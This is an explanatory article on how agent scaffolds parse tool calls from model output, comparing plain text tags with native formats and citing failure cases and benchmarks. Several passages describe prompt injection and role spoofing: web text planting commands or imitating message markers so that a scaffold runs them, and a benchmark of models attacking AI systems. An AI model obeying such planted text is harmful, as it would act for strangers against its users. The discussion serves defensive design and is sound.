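# Reliability of tag-based output parsing in LLM agent scaffolds

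## How a program turns model text into actions

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot by itself search the web, run a shell command or edit a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." An agent gets those abilities from a program around the model called the scaffold, which many developers call a "harness" or "wrapper". The scaffold builds the model's input, searches its output for commands, and carries out any it finds.

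Looking through the text for commands is called output parsing, and the code that does it is the parser. In tag-based parsing, reserved strings known as command tags mark where a command starts and stops. Suppose a user wants to know whether it is raining in Oslo. The model's training ended months ago, so it has no information about today's weather, but the instructions at the top of the conversation explain that it can search by putting a query between two search tags. It writes:

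```
<search>weather Oslo</search>
```

Those 29 characters do nothing on their own. A search happens only because a program is checking for them.

### The loop, step by step

The scaffold keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the user's messages, assistant for the model's turns, and tool for tool results. The model takes its input as a sequence of tokens, the numbered pieces of text (often a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. A set of rules called the chat template joins the messages into one such sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide for a widely used open-source library, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, even when the result looks like a conversation.

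Templates often insert reserved tokens, also known as special or control tokens, to show where one message ends and the next begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines them as vocabulary entries that carry structural meaning rather than linguistic content. They are useful because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, never splits a reserved token or merges it with its neighbours. *LLMON* (2026) relies on this property in proposing a markup language built from reserved tokens.

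Many templates end the sequence by opening an empty assistant message. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Two models built from the same base model can need different templates, so a template that works for one may badly degrade the other's performance.

Now the model generates, computing each token from everything before it. Something has to end that. A model that kept going past the closing tag could easily write its own search results, plausible and invented, so the scaffold sets a stop condition. *Search-R1* (2025), a method for training models to search while they reason, gives the whole loop as pseudocode, and there generation halts at a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or the token that ends the sequence. (The pseudocode treats a closing tag as a single token. In a vocabulary that does not reserve it, the tag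 will usually span several, and the program has to check the tail of the decoded text instead.)

Next the parser finds the pair of tags and extracts "weather Oslo". There is more than one way to do this. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar training method, takes the text between the last opening tag and the closing tag that stopped generation, so a stray opening tag earlier in the model's reasoning does no harm. When the parser in *Search-R1* finds neither a search nor an answer, the program appends a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that its action was not correct and that it will rethink. Generation then resumes, up to a fixed limit on the number of actions. LangChain, a library of ready-made scaffold parts, includes *XMLAgentOutputParser*, which sorts the model's output into an action to carry out or a final answer that ends the run.

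The scaffold passes the two words to its search module and adds the results to the conversation. The two training methods insert the results directly into the running text, between another pair of tags. Scaffolds built on chat interfaces add the results as a new message, and the template runs again over the longer conversation. With the forecast now in its input, the model writes a sentence for the user that contains no command, and the loop ends. Anthropic expresses this rule through a field called the stop reason. While its value is "tool_use", the application runs the tools and sends another request; on any other value, it leaves the loop.

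Many developers write little parsing code themselves because a serving stack does the parsing for them. This software runs the model, formats its input and, in many set-ups, parses its output before the scaffold receives it. vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains that operators of vLLM, an open-source serving stack, choose a parser to suit the model and sometimes a template as well. Modular's *ToolParser*, the reference page of another stack, describes such a parser as turning the model's format into a generic tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments. The serving layer then translates the generic call for the interface the developer is using.

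Mistakes in formatting the model's input also cause problems. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns companies hosting its open models that incorrectly formatted prompts will, at a minimum, make function calling worse.

### One call in three notations

The search tag above is the simplest notation. It requires a few lines of code to read the result and a model that can follow an instruction. LangChain's variant uses one pair of tags for the tool's name and another for its input. Neither version describes what a valid input looks like.

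JSON, a text notation for named fields and their values, makes room for that. The Oslo search becomes:

```
{"name": "search", "arguments": "{\"query\": \"weather Oslo\"}"}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes calls in this format. The arguments are a JSON string that the application has to decode separately, and a real response also includes an identifier so that the scaffold can match each result to its call. The developer supplies a schema beforehand, which formally describes the fields and types that the arguments may have. For this search, the schema would require one field, "query", containing text. Code can then reject a call if the field is missing or contains a number, before anything runs.

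Native markup is the notation a model learned in training, often with reserved tokens at the joints. OpenAI publishes the markup of its gpt-oss models under the name harmony. Here is the same search in harmony, where the long numbers stand for reserved tokens and the rest is ordinary text:

```
200006 assistant 200005 commentary to=functions.search
200003 json 200008 {"query": "weather Oslo"} 200012
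```

Token 200006 opens a message. Token 200005 introduces its channel, a label that separates internal traffic from text for the user. Token 200003 precedes the data type, and token 200008 separates the header from the content. Token 200012 marks the end of a tool call and signals the serving stack to stop generating. The search results return in a new message, with the function's name as its role.

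The JSON object a developer receives is often the provider's parsed version of markup the model wrote. In this arrangement, usually called native tool calling, the model writes the call in a notation it learned in training, and the provider's server parses it and returns structured data. For example, OpenAI notes that developers who use gpt-oss through an API don't need to worry about its harmony format, because the serving side handles the formatting.

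Many such parsers exist because model families use different markup. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing* lists separate ones for Kimi K2, MiniMax M2 and DeepSeek V4, and two more for DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. Some models write their calls as a Python list. Llama 3.2 puts no token before or after the list, and according to vLLM, the community has not agreed on which tokens models should use there.

### Commands and prose in one channel

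By the second round of the Oslo conversation, a single token sequence holds the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, a command, and a passage from a website that a stranger wrote. Engineers call this in-band signalling, meaning that control signals travel in the same channel as the content they control.

Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that in the 1960s, callers could get a free call by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because commands to the switch traveled on the same path as voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this kind of trick kept working until a new system in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that anyone can separate commands from data in an LLM, at least for now, because much of an LLM's usefulness comes from letting data change what it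 does.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C makes a related argument by comparing LLMs with databases. Attackers used to insert commands into database queries through web forms. Programmers can permanently prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the input as an instruction. He argues that an LLM has no such distinction between input and instructions to enforce, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

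Reserved tokens restore part of the separation. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that only the chat template can introduce these tokens. If a web page contains the spelling of a message marker, the tokenizer splits it into several ordinary tokens, while the real marker has a token ID that no outsider can type. Whether a model reliably treats the lookalike as ordinary text is a separate, empirical question.

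The protection can also fail when software reads the model's output, because a reserved token and ordinary text that imitates it look the same once decoded into characters. OpenAI's harmony library parses the token numbers themselves. vLLM's *kimi k2 tool parser* instead searches the decoded text for markers using a regular expression (a pattern for finding text), which matches real markers and imitations alike.

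### How a command goes wrong

A parser can miss a command that a human reader would understand. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of debugging the Kimi K2 model, describes one case. Kimi's format requires call identifiers of the form "functions.search:2", but the model wrote "search:2". The parser looked for the function's name after the first full stop. The identifier had no full stop, so the parser raised an error and discarded the call. In the Oslo example, a parser that matches the opening tag exactly would miss the command if the tag had a capital S.

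A scaffold can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary text as a command. Suppose the user asks how the assistant looks things up, and the model explains that it writes `<search>your query</search>`. A simple scaffold will then search for "your query". LangChain addresses part of this problem by escaping tags. Its formatting code replaces any tags inside a tool's name or input with stand-ins in double square brackets, and the parser later restores them. This works only if the formatting code and the parser follow the same convention. An attacker can also exploit this mistake through prompt injection, planting text in material the model will read and hoping the model follows it as an instruction. The planted text may include a ready-made command.

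The command can also change before it reaches the tool. A model that wants to look up the tag itself might write `<search>what does </search> mean</search>`. Generation stops at the first closing tag, so the search engine receives only "what does" and returns results for a query the model did not intend. Text can also change on its way into the model. In the Kimi case, vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the chat template then printed that list, brackets included, into the prompt just before the record of an earlier tool call. The malformed prompt disrupted what the model wrote next.

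The harm depends partly on whether anything reports an error. If a scaffold leaves its loop whenever it finds no tool call, it will treat a missed command as a finished answer, and the user will get a promise to check the weather and nothing more. This is a silent failure. It produces no error, so it looks like a normal result or a decision not to act. The rethink sentence in *Search-R1* is one defence, but a program can add it only when it has noticed that no valid action came out, so it would not help with the truncated query.

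### Four views and four questions

Developers and researchers hold four main views on how a program should turn model text into actions, and many systems combine them. Supporters of plain tags want the scaffold to read simple text that any capable model can write and any developer can inspect, as in ReAct, a prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions. Model providers favour formats that models learn in training. Anthropic reports that Claude calls tools more reliably when their schemas were part of its training, and advises developers to use a tool call for any decision they would otherwise extract from model output with a regular expression. Others would enforce the format during generation through constrained decoding, which excludes any token that would break the schema. OpenAI recommends always switching on strict mode, a setting that makes calls match their schema.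 David C emphasises safeguards outside the model, in deterministic code that limits what the system may do regardless of what the model writes.

The sources disagree on four questions. The first is whether a required format makes a model less accurate, which would count against enforcing one and in favor of looser text. The second is whether a tool call goes missing because the model failed to write it or because the interface failed to read it, which determines whether more training or better parsers would help. The third is whether outside text, such as a web page or an email, can pass as a command or a message boundary. If it can, no notation is safe enough to carry authority by itself. The fourth is whether the action that runs matches the call the model wrote. A valid format helps little if something between the parser and the tool changes what the call does.

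## The case for plain text tags read by the scaffold

Developers were building agents on plain text before providers sold interfaces for tool calls. Much of that work descends from one prompting method. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the Google model PaLM-540B a handful of worked examples and no extra training. In each example, a person had solved a task in labelled lines. A Thought line held free-form reasoning, an Action line held a command, and an Observation line held whatever the command returned. For factual questions, the model had three commands over Wikipedia: search[entity] returned the first five sentences of a page, lookup[string] returned the next sentence containing the string, and finish[answer] ended the task. In this style, the search for the weather in Oslo looks like this:

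```
Thought: I have no weather data, so I need to look it up.
Action: search[weather Oslo]
```

The result comes back as an Observation line, and the model continues with its next Thought. Yao and colleagues used six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, a set of claims to verify. They found that adding more examples did not improve performance.

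Deleting the Thought lines from the examples lowered accuracy only slightly, from 27.4% to 25.7% on HotpotQA and from 60.9% to 58.9% on FEVER. The big gains came on a text game (ALFWorld) and a simulated shopping site (WebShop), where prompts with one or two examples beat systems trained on thousands of task instances by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, the gains came from how closely the examples resembled the task, and interleaving reasoning with actions brought no benefit. Trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could hurt performance. Under either explanation, a developer who wants a model to write an unfamiliar notation would show it examples. But if success depends on close resemblance, the model may also make formatting errors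 when a real task differs from the examples.

ReAct prompting also needed a strong model. On HotpotQA, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models did worse with ReAct than with any of the three other prompting methods that Yao and colleagues compared. After training on 3,000 successful examples, the models did best with ReAct. Tags therefore work with any model that follows a format well, and even in 2022 the remedy for weaker models was training.

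### What developers gain

LangChain's early parsers read labelled lines like these. Other developers preferred XML tags. The system prompt of the coding agent *Cline* defines a separate tag for each tool, so to read a file the model writes:

```
<read_file>
<path>src/main.py</path>
</read_file>
```

The tag for running a shell command has two inner tags, one for the command and one in which the model writes whether the command requires approval.

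Because all of this is text in a prompt, a developer can move it from one provider's model to another's, or to a model on a laptop, without waiting for anyone to write a chat template or a server-side parser. Roo Code's *XML Tags May Be More Reliable Than Native Function Calling* (2025), a post by the makers of another coding agent, argues that tags also behave more consistently across models. It suggests that models already know the format because training data is full of XML. The evidence is mostly a remark by Paige Bailey of Google DeepMind about Cline's experience, and Roo Code admits that "the data is thin". In December 2025, Roo Code made native calls the default for models that support them.

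Tags also let a model write several paragraphs of reasoning and then the command in the same response. Some designs do without tags and let the model name its tool in ordinary sentences.

The advantage is clearest with code. Suppose the model wants to save this program:

```
print("Oslo")
print("rain")
```

Between tags, it writes those two lines as they are. In a JSON string, it has to write:

```
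"print(\"Oslo\")\nprint(\"rain\")"
```

When a program is sent as a string in a JSON tool call, every quotation mark needs a backslash, every line break becomes a two-character code, and every backslash already in the program needs another in front of it. One missing backslash in a 400-line file can invalidate the whole call.

Debugging is easier too, because the developer sees everything the model wrote. Yao and colleagues point out that people can inspect the reasoning in a ReAct transcript and edit a thought midway to correct the agent. According to Roo Code, errors in native calls happen in a layer that the developer cannot inspect.

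The developer also owns the prompt and the parser, and can improve them without anyone's permission. Cline's *Improving Diff Edits by 10%* reports that a new algorithm for applying edits, together with prompts tailored to each model, raised the success rate of targeted file edits by over 10% on average without requiring a new model.

### Inside the parser

The core of LangChain's parser for ReAct-style output is one regular expression. LangChain splits the command over two lines, "Action:" for the tool's name and "Action Input:" for its argument. The code finds the first "Action:" and takes everything up to the next "Action Input:" as the name and everything after that, to the end of the text, as the argument. For a final answer, it keeps only what follows the last "Final Answer:". NVIDIA's agent toolkit still has a parser of this style, *nat.agent.react_agent.output_parser*, which uses the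 same error messages.

The parser can safely read to the end of the text only if the model stops before it writes an Observation line. Otherwise the parser sends the invented result to the search engine as part of the query. Scaffolds therefore set "Observation:" as a stop sequence, a string at which the server halts generation. Many servers leave the stop sequence out of the text they return, so a scaffold that stops on a closing tag may have to put the tag back before it looks for a complete pair.

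A parser that tidies the model's output can change a command. After extracting the argument, LangChain's parser strips quotation marks from both ends. If the model puts "weather Oslo" in quotation marks to search for the exact phrase, it gets an ordinary search instead. If the query is `site:yr.no "weather Oslo"`, the parser removes only the last quotation mark, and the search engine receives `site:yr.no "weather Oslo`. The parser reports no error in either case.

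An older parser from LangChain reads only the last line of the output and requires ReAct's square brackets there, so it doesn't act on a command the model considered earlier and dropped. But a polite sentence after the command causes an error, and a query that contains brackets is cut off at the first closing one: `search[what does list[0] do]` reaches the tool as "what does list[0". LangChain also loosened another regular expression because it rejected seemingly valid output with a line break after "Action:" or "Action Input:".

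Scaffolds that carry code tend to use a format that only resembles XML. They search for the exact tag strings and treat everything in between as raw text. A real XML parser would check that every opening tag has a matching close, and it would handle nested tags, which a simple regular expression does not. But it would also reject any text that breaks the rules of XML, as program code often does. In XML, a bare `<` opens a tag and a bare `&` opens a coded character, so the line `if (a < b && c)` is illegal unless the model writes `&lt;` for the `<` and `&amp;` for each `&`. Tags were supposed to avoid this kind of escaping.

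Streaming also makes tags harder to parse. Many scaffolds parse while the model is still writing, so that the user can watch a file appear. The text arrives in arbitrary pieces, which can split a tag into `</fi` and `le>`. A parser that examines each piece separately misses the tag, and one that displays text immediately shows the user half of it. The usual fix is to hold back any ending that could be the start of a tag until more text arrives.

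The code editor Zed tests its edit parser on text split at random points, but the parser still had trouble with incorrect closing tags. In *Fix Sonnet's regression*, Syvokon describes Anthropic's Sonnet model ending some edits with closing tags for a tool call, where Zed's format required a closing tag for the new text. Syvokon made the parser accept the wrong ending, and noted that switching to streamed tool calls would be a better fix but more work. Apparently a model can carry habits from one notation into another, which counts against the claim that tags are a neutral format.

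### When the content contains the tag

A search query that contains its own closing tag gets cut short, which programmers call a delimiter collision. The damage can be worse with files. Suppose a scaffold saves whatever stands between two file tags, and a user asks for a short guide to how the assistant works:

```
<file path="guide.md">
The assistant saves a file by writing its text
and closing with </file> on a new line.
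Keep a backup before you edit anything.
</file>
```

A parser that stops at the first closing tag saves this:

```
The assistant saves a file by writing its text
and closing with
```

The rest of the guide appears in the chat as prose, with a stray closing tag at the end. The tool reports success because the save worked, so neither the model nor the user is warned that half the guide is missing.

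*message parser*, part of a coding agent's source code, has this weakness. It takes everything up to the first closing tag as the file's content, then cleans out Markdown syntax and escaped tags unless the file's name ends in .md. If that cleaning restores every escaped tag, a web page that should display the characters `<b>` will contain a working bold tag instead.

Ending the file at the last closing tag would save the guide correctly, but if a response held two files, it would save them and any text between them as one. Matching nested pairs also fails, because the guide contains a closing tag with no opening tag.

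Escaping works if the model does it every time and the parser undoes it exactly once. A more reliable fix, long used in email and shell scripts, is a delimiter that the content is very unlikely to contain. The scaffold could generate a random one for each session, such as `</file-7f3a>`. The model then has to copy that string correctly, and a model that mistypes ordinary tags may well mistype this one.

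Tags that the model only mentions are harder to handle. Mentioning a search tag may trigger a pointless search, which does little harm. But if a coding agent's model explains how it would delete the build folder and includes the command tags, the scaffold deletes the folder. Better tag matching doesn't prevent this, because the example and a real command can be identical character for character, and only the surrounding prose shows whether the command is meant to run.

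LangChain's ReAct parser has a milder version of this problem, because it checks whether "Final Answer:" occurs anywhere in the output. If the model writes "I can't give a Final Answer: I still need data" and includes no action, the run ends and the user receives "I still need data". If the output also includes a valid action, the parser raises an error and the action does not run.

Developers can add rules, such as ignoring tags inside code blocks or accepting a command only at the end of a message, but each rule will also discard some real commands. Roo Code switched off its XML parser for models using native calls to avoid "mis-parsed XML-like snippets". Parsing errors are more dangerous if a model copies its tags from a hostile web page, since the scaffold may run those too.

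### How often models get the tags wrong

Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (June 2025) counted the syntax errors twelve models made in their benchmark, *AIRTBench*. The models attacked AI systems in 70 security challenges by writing Python code between execute_code tags. Each model had 700 runs, ten per challenge, except GPT-4.5, which had 366 because OpenAI deprecated it during the test. Some models opened with the right tag but closed with `</code>`. Others nested tags wrongly, failed to escape special characters, or stopped before the closing tag.

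| Model | Runs with a syntax error | Runs that solved the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.9% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.0% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.4% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama 4 17B | 40.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.7% | 16.9% |
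| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 99.6% | 0.6% |

These rates seem to count strongly against the idea that tags work with any model, and they are at least evidence that models differ enormously. Roo Code (2025) had similar trouble in practice and rewrote its XML formatting instructions in May of that year, largely because of problems with Gemini 2.5. But all twelve models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and providers have released several generations since, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models would do.

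They are also shares of runs, and a run could contain up to 100 steps. Unsuccessful runs with the Qwen model averaged 193 messages, or about 96 turns by the model. If each turn held one call and errors were independent, an error rate of 5.5% per call would produce at least one error in 99.6% of runs of that length. Dawson and colleagues' conclusion that the model was essentially incapable of using tools effectively in this environment seems too strong, because some of its commands reached the challenge server. The model hit the server's request limit in 87 runs, and only three of its runs had no syntax errors, so in at least 84 runs it both made a syntax error and reached the server.

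It is also uncertain whether every error came from a tag. Dawson and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to malformed tags, but "SyntaxError" is also Python's name for faulty code, and their counts by model do not separate tag errors from code errors.

They also report that each 10% reduction in errors was associated with 12.3% more successful submissions. This correlation is hard to interpret because weak models tend to break tags and fail challenges for the same underlying reason, and there are clear exceptions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made syntax errors in ten times as large a share of its runs as o3-mini did, yet more of its runs succeeded.

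### Repair, retry and error feedback

When a parser can tell what the model probably meant, the scaffold can repair the command. It might accept a wrong closing tag, as Zed does, or supply a missing one. But these repairs are guesses. If the model ran out of tokens halfway through a file, the output looks the same as if it had finished the file and forgotten the tag, and adding the tag would save half a file as though it were whole. A more cautious scaffold uses what it recovers only to write a better error message.

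Error messages let the model correct its own output. When LangChain's ReAct parser finds no action, it can send back a message that "Action:" is missing after "Thought:", and the model tries again. Without such handling, the error can stop the program, as in an example in LangChain's *Handle parsing errors*. For developers who keep hitting parse errors, LangChain's *OUTPUT_PARSING_FAILURE* first suggests considering tool calling or another structured method that needs no output parser. It also suggests more precise instructions, a more capable model or retries by an LLM.

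Retries are attractive because small error rates compound over a long task. If each call parses with probability 0.99, the probability that 100 calls all parse is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Now allow one retry per call, and suppose the retry is independent of the first attempt. A call fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the probability that all 100 calls get through is

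0.9999^100 ≈ 0.99.

If each of 100 calls has a 1% chance of failing, a single retry per failed call raises the chance that all of them succeed from 37% to 99%, provided that retries fail independently of first attempts. If retries instead fail half the time, that chance is only 61%. The scaffold doesn't retry silent failures because it can't detect them.

There are good reasons to doubt that retries are independent. The same model faces nearly the same prompt, so whatever caused the error is probably still there. The failed attempt may also make another error more likely. ReAct works because models copy the notation in their examples, and a malformed command left in the conversation is one more example to copy. Yao and colleagues found that their model sometimes got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. A draft software change, *fix: improve XML tool call error recovery* (February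 2026), addresses a similar loop in a coding agent. Grok, Gemini and other models intermittently wrote XML tags where the scaffold required native calls, and the resulting errors blocked further progress.

Deleting the failed attempt doesn't necessarily help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites research on very small models in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. Retrying from a conversation with no trace of the failure led to the most repetition. A description of the failure, written by the scaffold, removed 76% of the harm done by the record.

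Woo and colleagues then tested how the delivery of an error message affects recovery, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They studied calls that parsed correctly but whose tools returned errors, so their results apply to malformed tags only by analogy. Some errors were temporary, and the model should have repeated the call. Others pointed to a value that the model should have corrected. Others could not be fixed, and the model should have stopped and told the user. They varied whether the error appeared in the tool's message or a user message, whether it came with a sentence of guidance, and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation.

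When the error stayed in the tool's message and the models got no guidance, five of the first six retried a call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, those five almost always acted correctly on errors that another call could fix. Llama-3.1-8B, however, kept calling tools after errors that no call could fix. It did so in all 60 cases even when instructed "Do not call any tool again." Placing a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60.

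They therefore chose to keep the failed call and add a new user message with the error and the guidance, and they built this method into a serving stack. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, this method raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 multi-turn tasks, it made no measurable difference. The evidence for keeping the failed call also comes mostly from the two Llama models that had the stopping problem. Without them, keeping the call did no better than deleting it in the synthetic tests.

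Identifying the error correctly seems to matter at least as much as where the message goes. The serving stack had to infer the type of error from its wording, and gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program given the exact fault beat it by another 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though its guidance stayed in the tool's message. This is mildly encouraging for tags, because a parser can often identify exactly which tag is missing.

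Woo and colleagues warn that repeating a call can also duplicate a write or a payment. A parse error is usually safer to retry than a tool error, since the malformed command never ran. But if the response contained several commands and the scaffold ran some before it reached the malformed one, those commands will run twice if the model writes the whole response again.

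## The case for tool-call formats built into the model

Cline and Roo Code, the two coding agents that had relied on XML tags, moved away from them in late 2025. The case for moving is that a model calls tools most reliably in the format its provider trained it on. The provider is also best placed to parse that format because it knows exactly which token IDs make it up.

When Kilo Code, another coding agent, added experimental support for native calls, it explained that training teaches a model when to call a function and how to return only arguments that match the declared signature. It said a model given its tags only in a prompt may mix prose into the markup, leave out required fields or invent tags. Zed's trouble with Sonnet fits this account, since the model closed its edits with a tag from a different notation. OpenAI goes further, warning that its open gpt-oss models will not work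 correctly without the harmony format.

### From ChatML to harmony

In early 2023, OpenAI introduced ChatML, a format that marks the start and end of each message with reserved tokens and names the role at the start. ChatML didn't define a format for commands inside a message, so developers still had to ask the model for one. That June, OpenAI introduced function calling, which let developers describe their functions in a separate field of the request. OpenAI had trained its models to answer with a function's name and JSON arguments.

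Many open models still use ChatML, and *ChatML vs Harmony* describes the usual combination as ChatML messages with XML-style tags for the tools. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have put a JSON object between two tool_call tags, a notation that Red Hat uses to illustrate how much formats differ between models. The Oslo search comes out like this:

```
[opening tool_call tag]
{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "weather Oslo"}}
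[closing tool_call tag]
```

A gpt-oss model writes its reasoning first and then the harmony call, shown here with a word in square brackets for each reserved token:

```
[channel] analysis [message] Need to use function search. [end]
[start] assistant [channel] commentary to=functions.search
[constrain] json [message] {"query": "weather Oslo"} [call]
```

Through an API, the developer receives much the same JSON object from either model. The server removes the markup and the gpt-oss model's reasoning, and adds the identifier, since neither model writes one. OpenAI advises against showing that reasoning to users because it did not train the analysis channel, which contains the reasoning, to the same safety standards as the final channel, which contains the answer.

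In the tagged version, the tool's name is inside the JSON, so one missing quotation mark can make both the name and the arguments unreadable to the parser. A harmony call puts the name in the message header, so the server can still identify the tool if the arguments are malformed. The server can also select the right schema before the model writes the first argument.

The header also helps a parser distinguish real calls from tags that a model only mentions. In harmony, a message is a call only if its header names a recipient. A gpt-oss model can therefore explain the search tool with examples, and a parser that reads the tokens won't treat the examples as calls.

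Harmony also limits a gpt-oss model to one function call at a time, because generation stops at the end of each call. A model that uses tags can write several calls in one message.

A developer who writes a harmony parser from a single example will probably get it wrong, because the recipient can appear in either of two parts of the header and the model may omit the token that introduces the data type. OpenAI recommends using its library instead.

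While the model is still calling tools, the scaffold has to include the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history along with each tool result. Once the model has given a final answer, the scaffold should generally drop that reasoning. It also has to replace the token that ended the answer with the ordinary end-of-message token before storing the message. These steps are simple, but a developer who misses one gives the model a conversation unlike those it saw in training. This risk is perhaps the best practical argument for leaving the format to the provider.

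Training also covers the format in which tools are defined in the input. Harmony lists functions in a syntax borrowed from TypeScript, and OpenAI says that following it closely makes function calling more accurate. OpenAI also trained the gpt-oss models to use two specific tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter, and recommends copying the original definitions of both. The models normally call these tools from the analysis channel, while calls to a developer's own functions go to the commentary channel.

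A model trained on a format can still deviate from it. According to OpenAI's guide, describing an output schema in the prompt influences a gpt-oss model but does not guarantee that it will follow the schema. To guarantee that, the serving stack has to enforce the schema while the model generates.

### Cline and Roo Code change formats

On October 31, 2025, Cline stopped describing XML tags in the system prompt and began sending tool definitions to the API as JSON schemas (Baumann, 2025, *Cline v3.35*). Baumann tells users to expect fewer "invalid API response" errors, because models return calls in a format "they were specifically trained to produce". He reports the largest improvement with OpenAI's gpt-5-codex, a "significant reduction in failed operations", but gives no failure rate from before or after the change.

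Baumann also reports that requests use about 15% fewer tokens, and attributes this to moving the tool definitions out of the system prompt. Moving them doesn't save tokens by itself, because the provider's server puts them back into the model's input. The saving presumably comes from writing the definitions more compactly or from dropping the instructions that taught the XML format, unless Cline counted only its own system prompt.

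He also cites the advantage that Cline can now read three files at once instead of one after another. That advantage seems to come more from the redesign than from native calls, since a parser can find three pairs of tags in a message about as easily as one.

Cline made the change only for recent models: Claude 4 and later, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, Grok Code and most versions of GPT-5. It kept the text format for models without native support.

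Roo Code was slower to accept native tool calls. In its April 2025 post in favor of XML, it complained that models making native calls sometimes got the arguments slightly wrong or invented a field that was not in the schema. Some of its users complained about XML instead. In the feature request *RFC*, moqimoqidea asked for native calls and claimed that about 10% of XML calls failed even with top models, as did over 15% of calls to apply_diff, the tool for editing part of a file. moqimoqidea also claimed that reliability fell as a conversation went on.

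These figures are one user's claim, not a measured failure rate of XML. They are also hard to reconcile with the benchmark by Dawson and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a syntax error in only 6.4% of whole runs. That benchmark used a single simple tag, so Roo Code's format may well have been harder. But apply_diff can also fail because the text to be replaced doesn't match the file, and a new notation would not fix that.

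On December 16, Roo Code (2025) made native calls the default for ten providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. It switched more providers the next day, and on December 18 it made native calls the default for every model that supports them. Roo Code's *Release v3.36.13* (2025) gives the reason as "improved reliability and performance", again without a failure rate.

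Native calls also caused new errors. Roo Code had to fix requests that servers rejected because the results of parallel calls were missing. It also found that Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI's strict mode could reject the schemas of tools that came through MCP, a protocol that lets outside programs offer tools to an agent. On the day of the final switch, Roo Code added a silent retry when a model fails to use a tool, and it now shows an error only after consecutive failures. This is sensible, but a user who sees fewer errors after the switch can't tell how much of the improvement came from the native format.

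At first, users could still choose XML in the settings, but Roo Code later removed the option, which drew some angry comments. One user was stuck on version 3.36.16 because the Bedrock servers they used had trouble with native calls. Another worked with organizations that permit only VS Code's built-in model interface, and in their tests every model failed from version 3.36.11 onwards unless they manually selected XML. Roo Code replied that its native integration worked with the models it had tested, and asked for details. In February 2026, a third user got an error from Bedrock through a proxy, and Roo Code suggested checking whether the proxy was rewriting requests. Users of local models also complained.

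These are only a handful of comments, and other users welcomed the change, but they point to a real drawback of native calls. Tags are sent as ordinary text, but a native call works only if every program between the scaffold and the model passes on the tool definitions, the structured call and its identifier. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, reports similar trouble with self-hosted models. He found that scaffolds that nominally support these models usually don't work well with them, and he mostly blamed the libraries the scaffolds share, particularly how those libraries handle tool calls.

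### A trained model meets an unfamiliar tool

Zechner wrote his own scaffold, Pi, and Pi's edit tool produced the most interesting evidence against native formats. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, investigated why some newer Claude models kept getting that tool's arguments wrong. A single call to the tool can make several replacements in a file, so its arguments contain a list of edits, each with an "oldText" and a "newText" field and nothing else. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote edits like this:

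```
{
  "oldText": "print(\"rain\")",
  "newText": "print(\"snow\")",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

Pi has no field called "requireUnique", so it rejects the call and prompts the model to try again. Across repeated trials, Ronacher saw more than a dozen invented fields, including "matchCase", "in_file", "notes" and "cost". In the rejected calls he inspected, the two real fields were correct to the byte, so the edit was right and only the added fields made the call invalid.

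The errors depended heavily on context. Ronacher could not reproduce them with a fresh request to edit a file. He then had Opus 4.8 continue a session from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem, and about 20% of attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate. Strict mode eliminated the errors in his runs.

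All of these rates come from one session, and Ronacher doesn't report how many times he ran it. They show that the problem exists and that strict mode can stop it, but a typical Pi user could see a much lower rate. More surprisingly, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both invented fields, while none of the older Claude models did. Ronacher also tested every available OpenAI Codex model except 5.6, and none of them invented fields.

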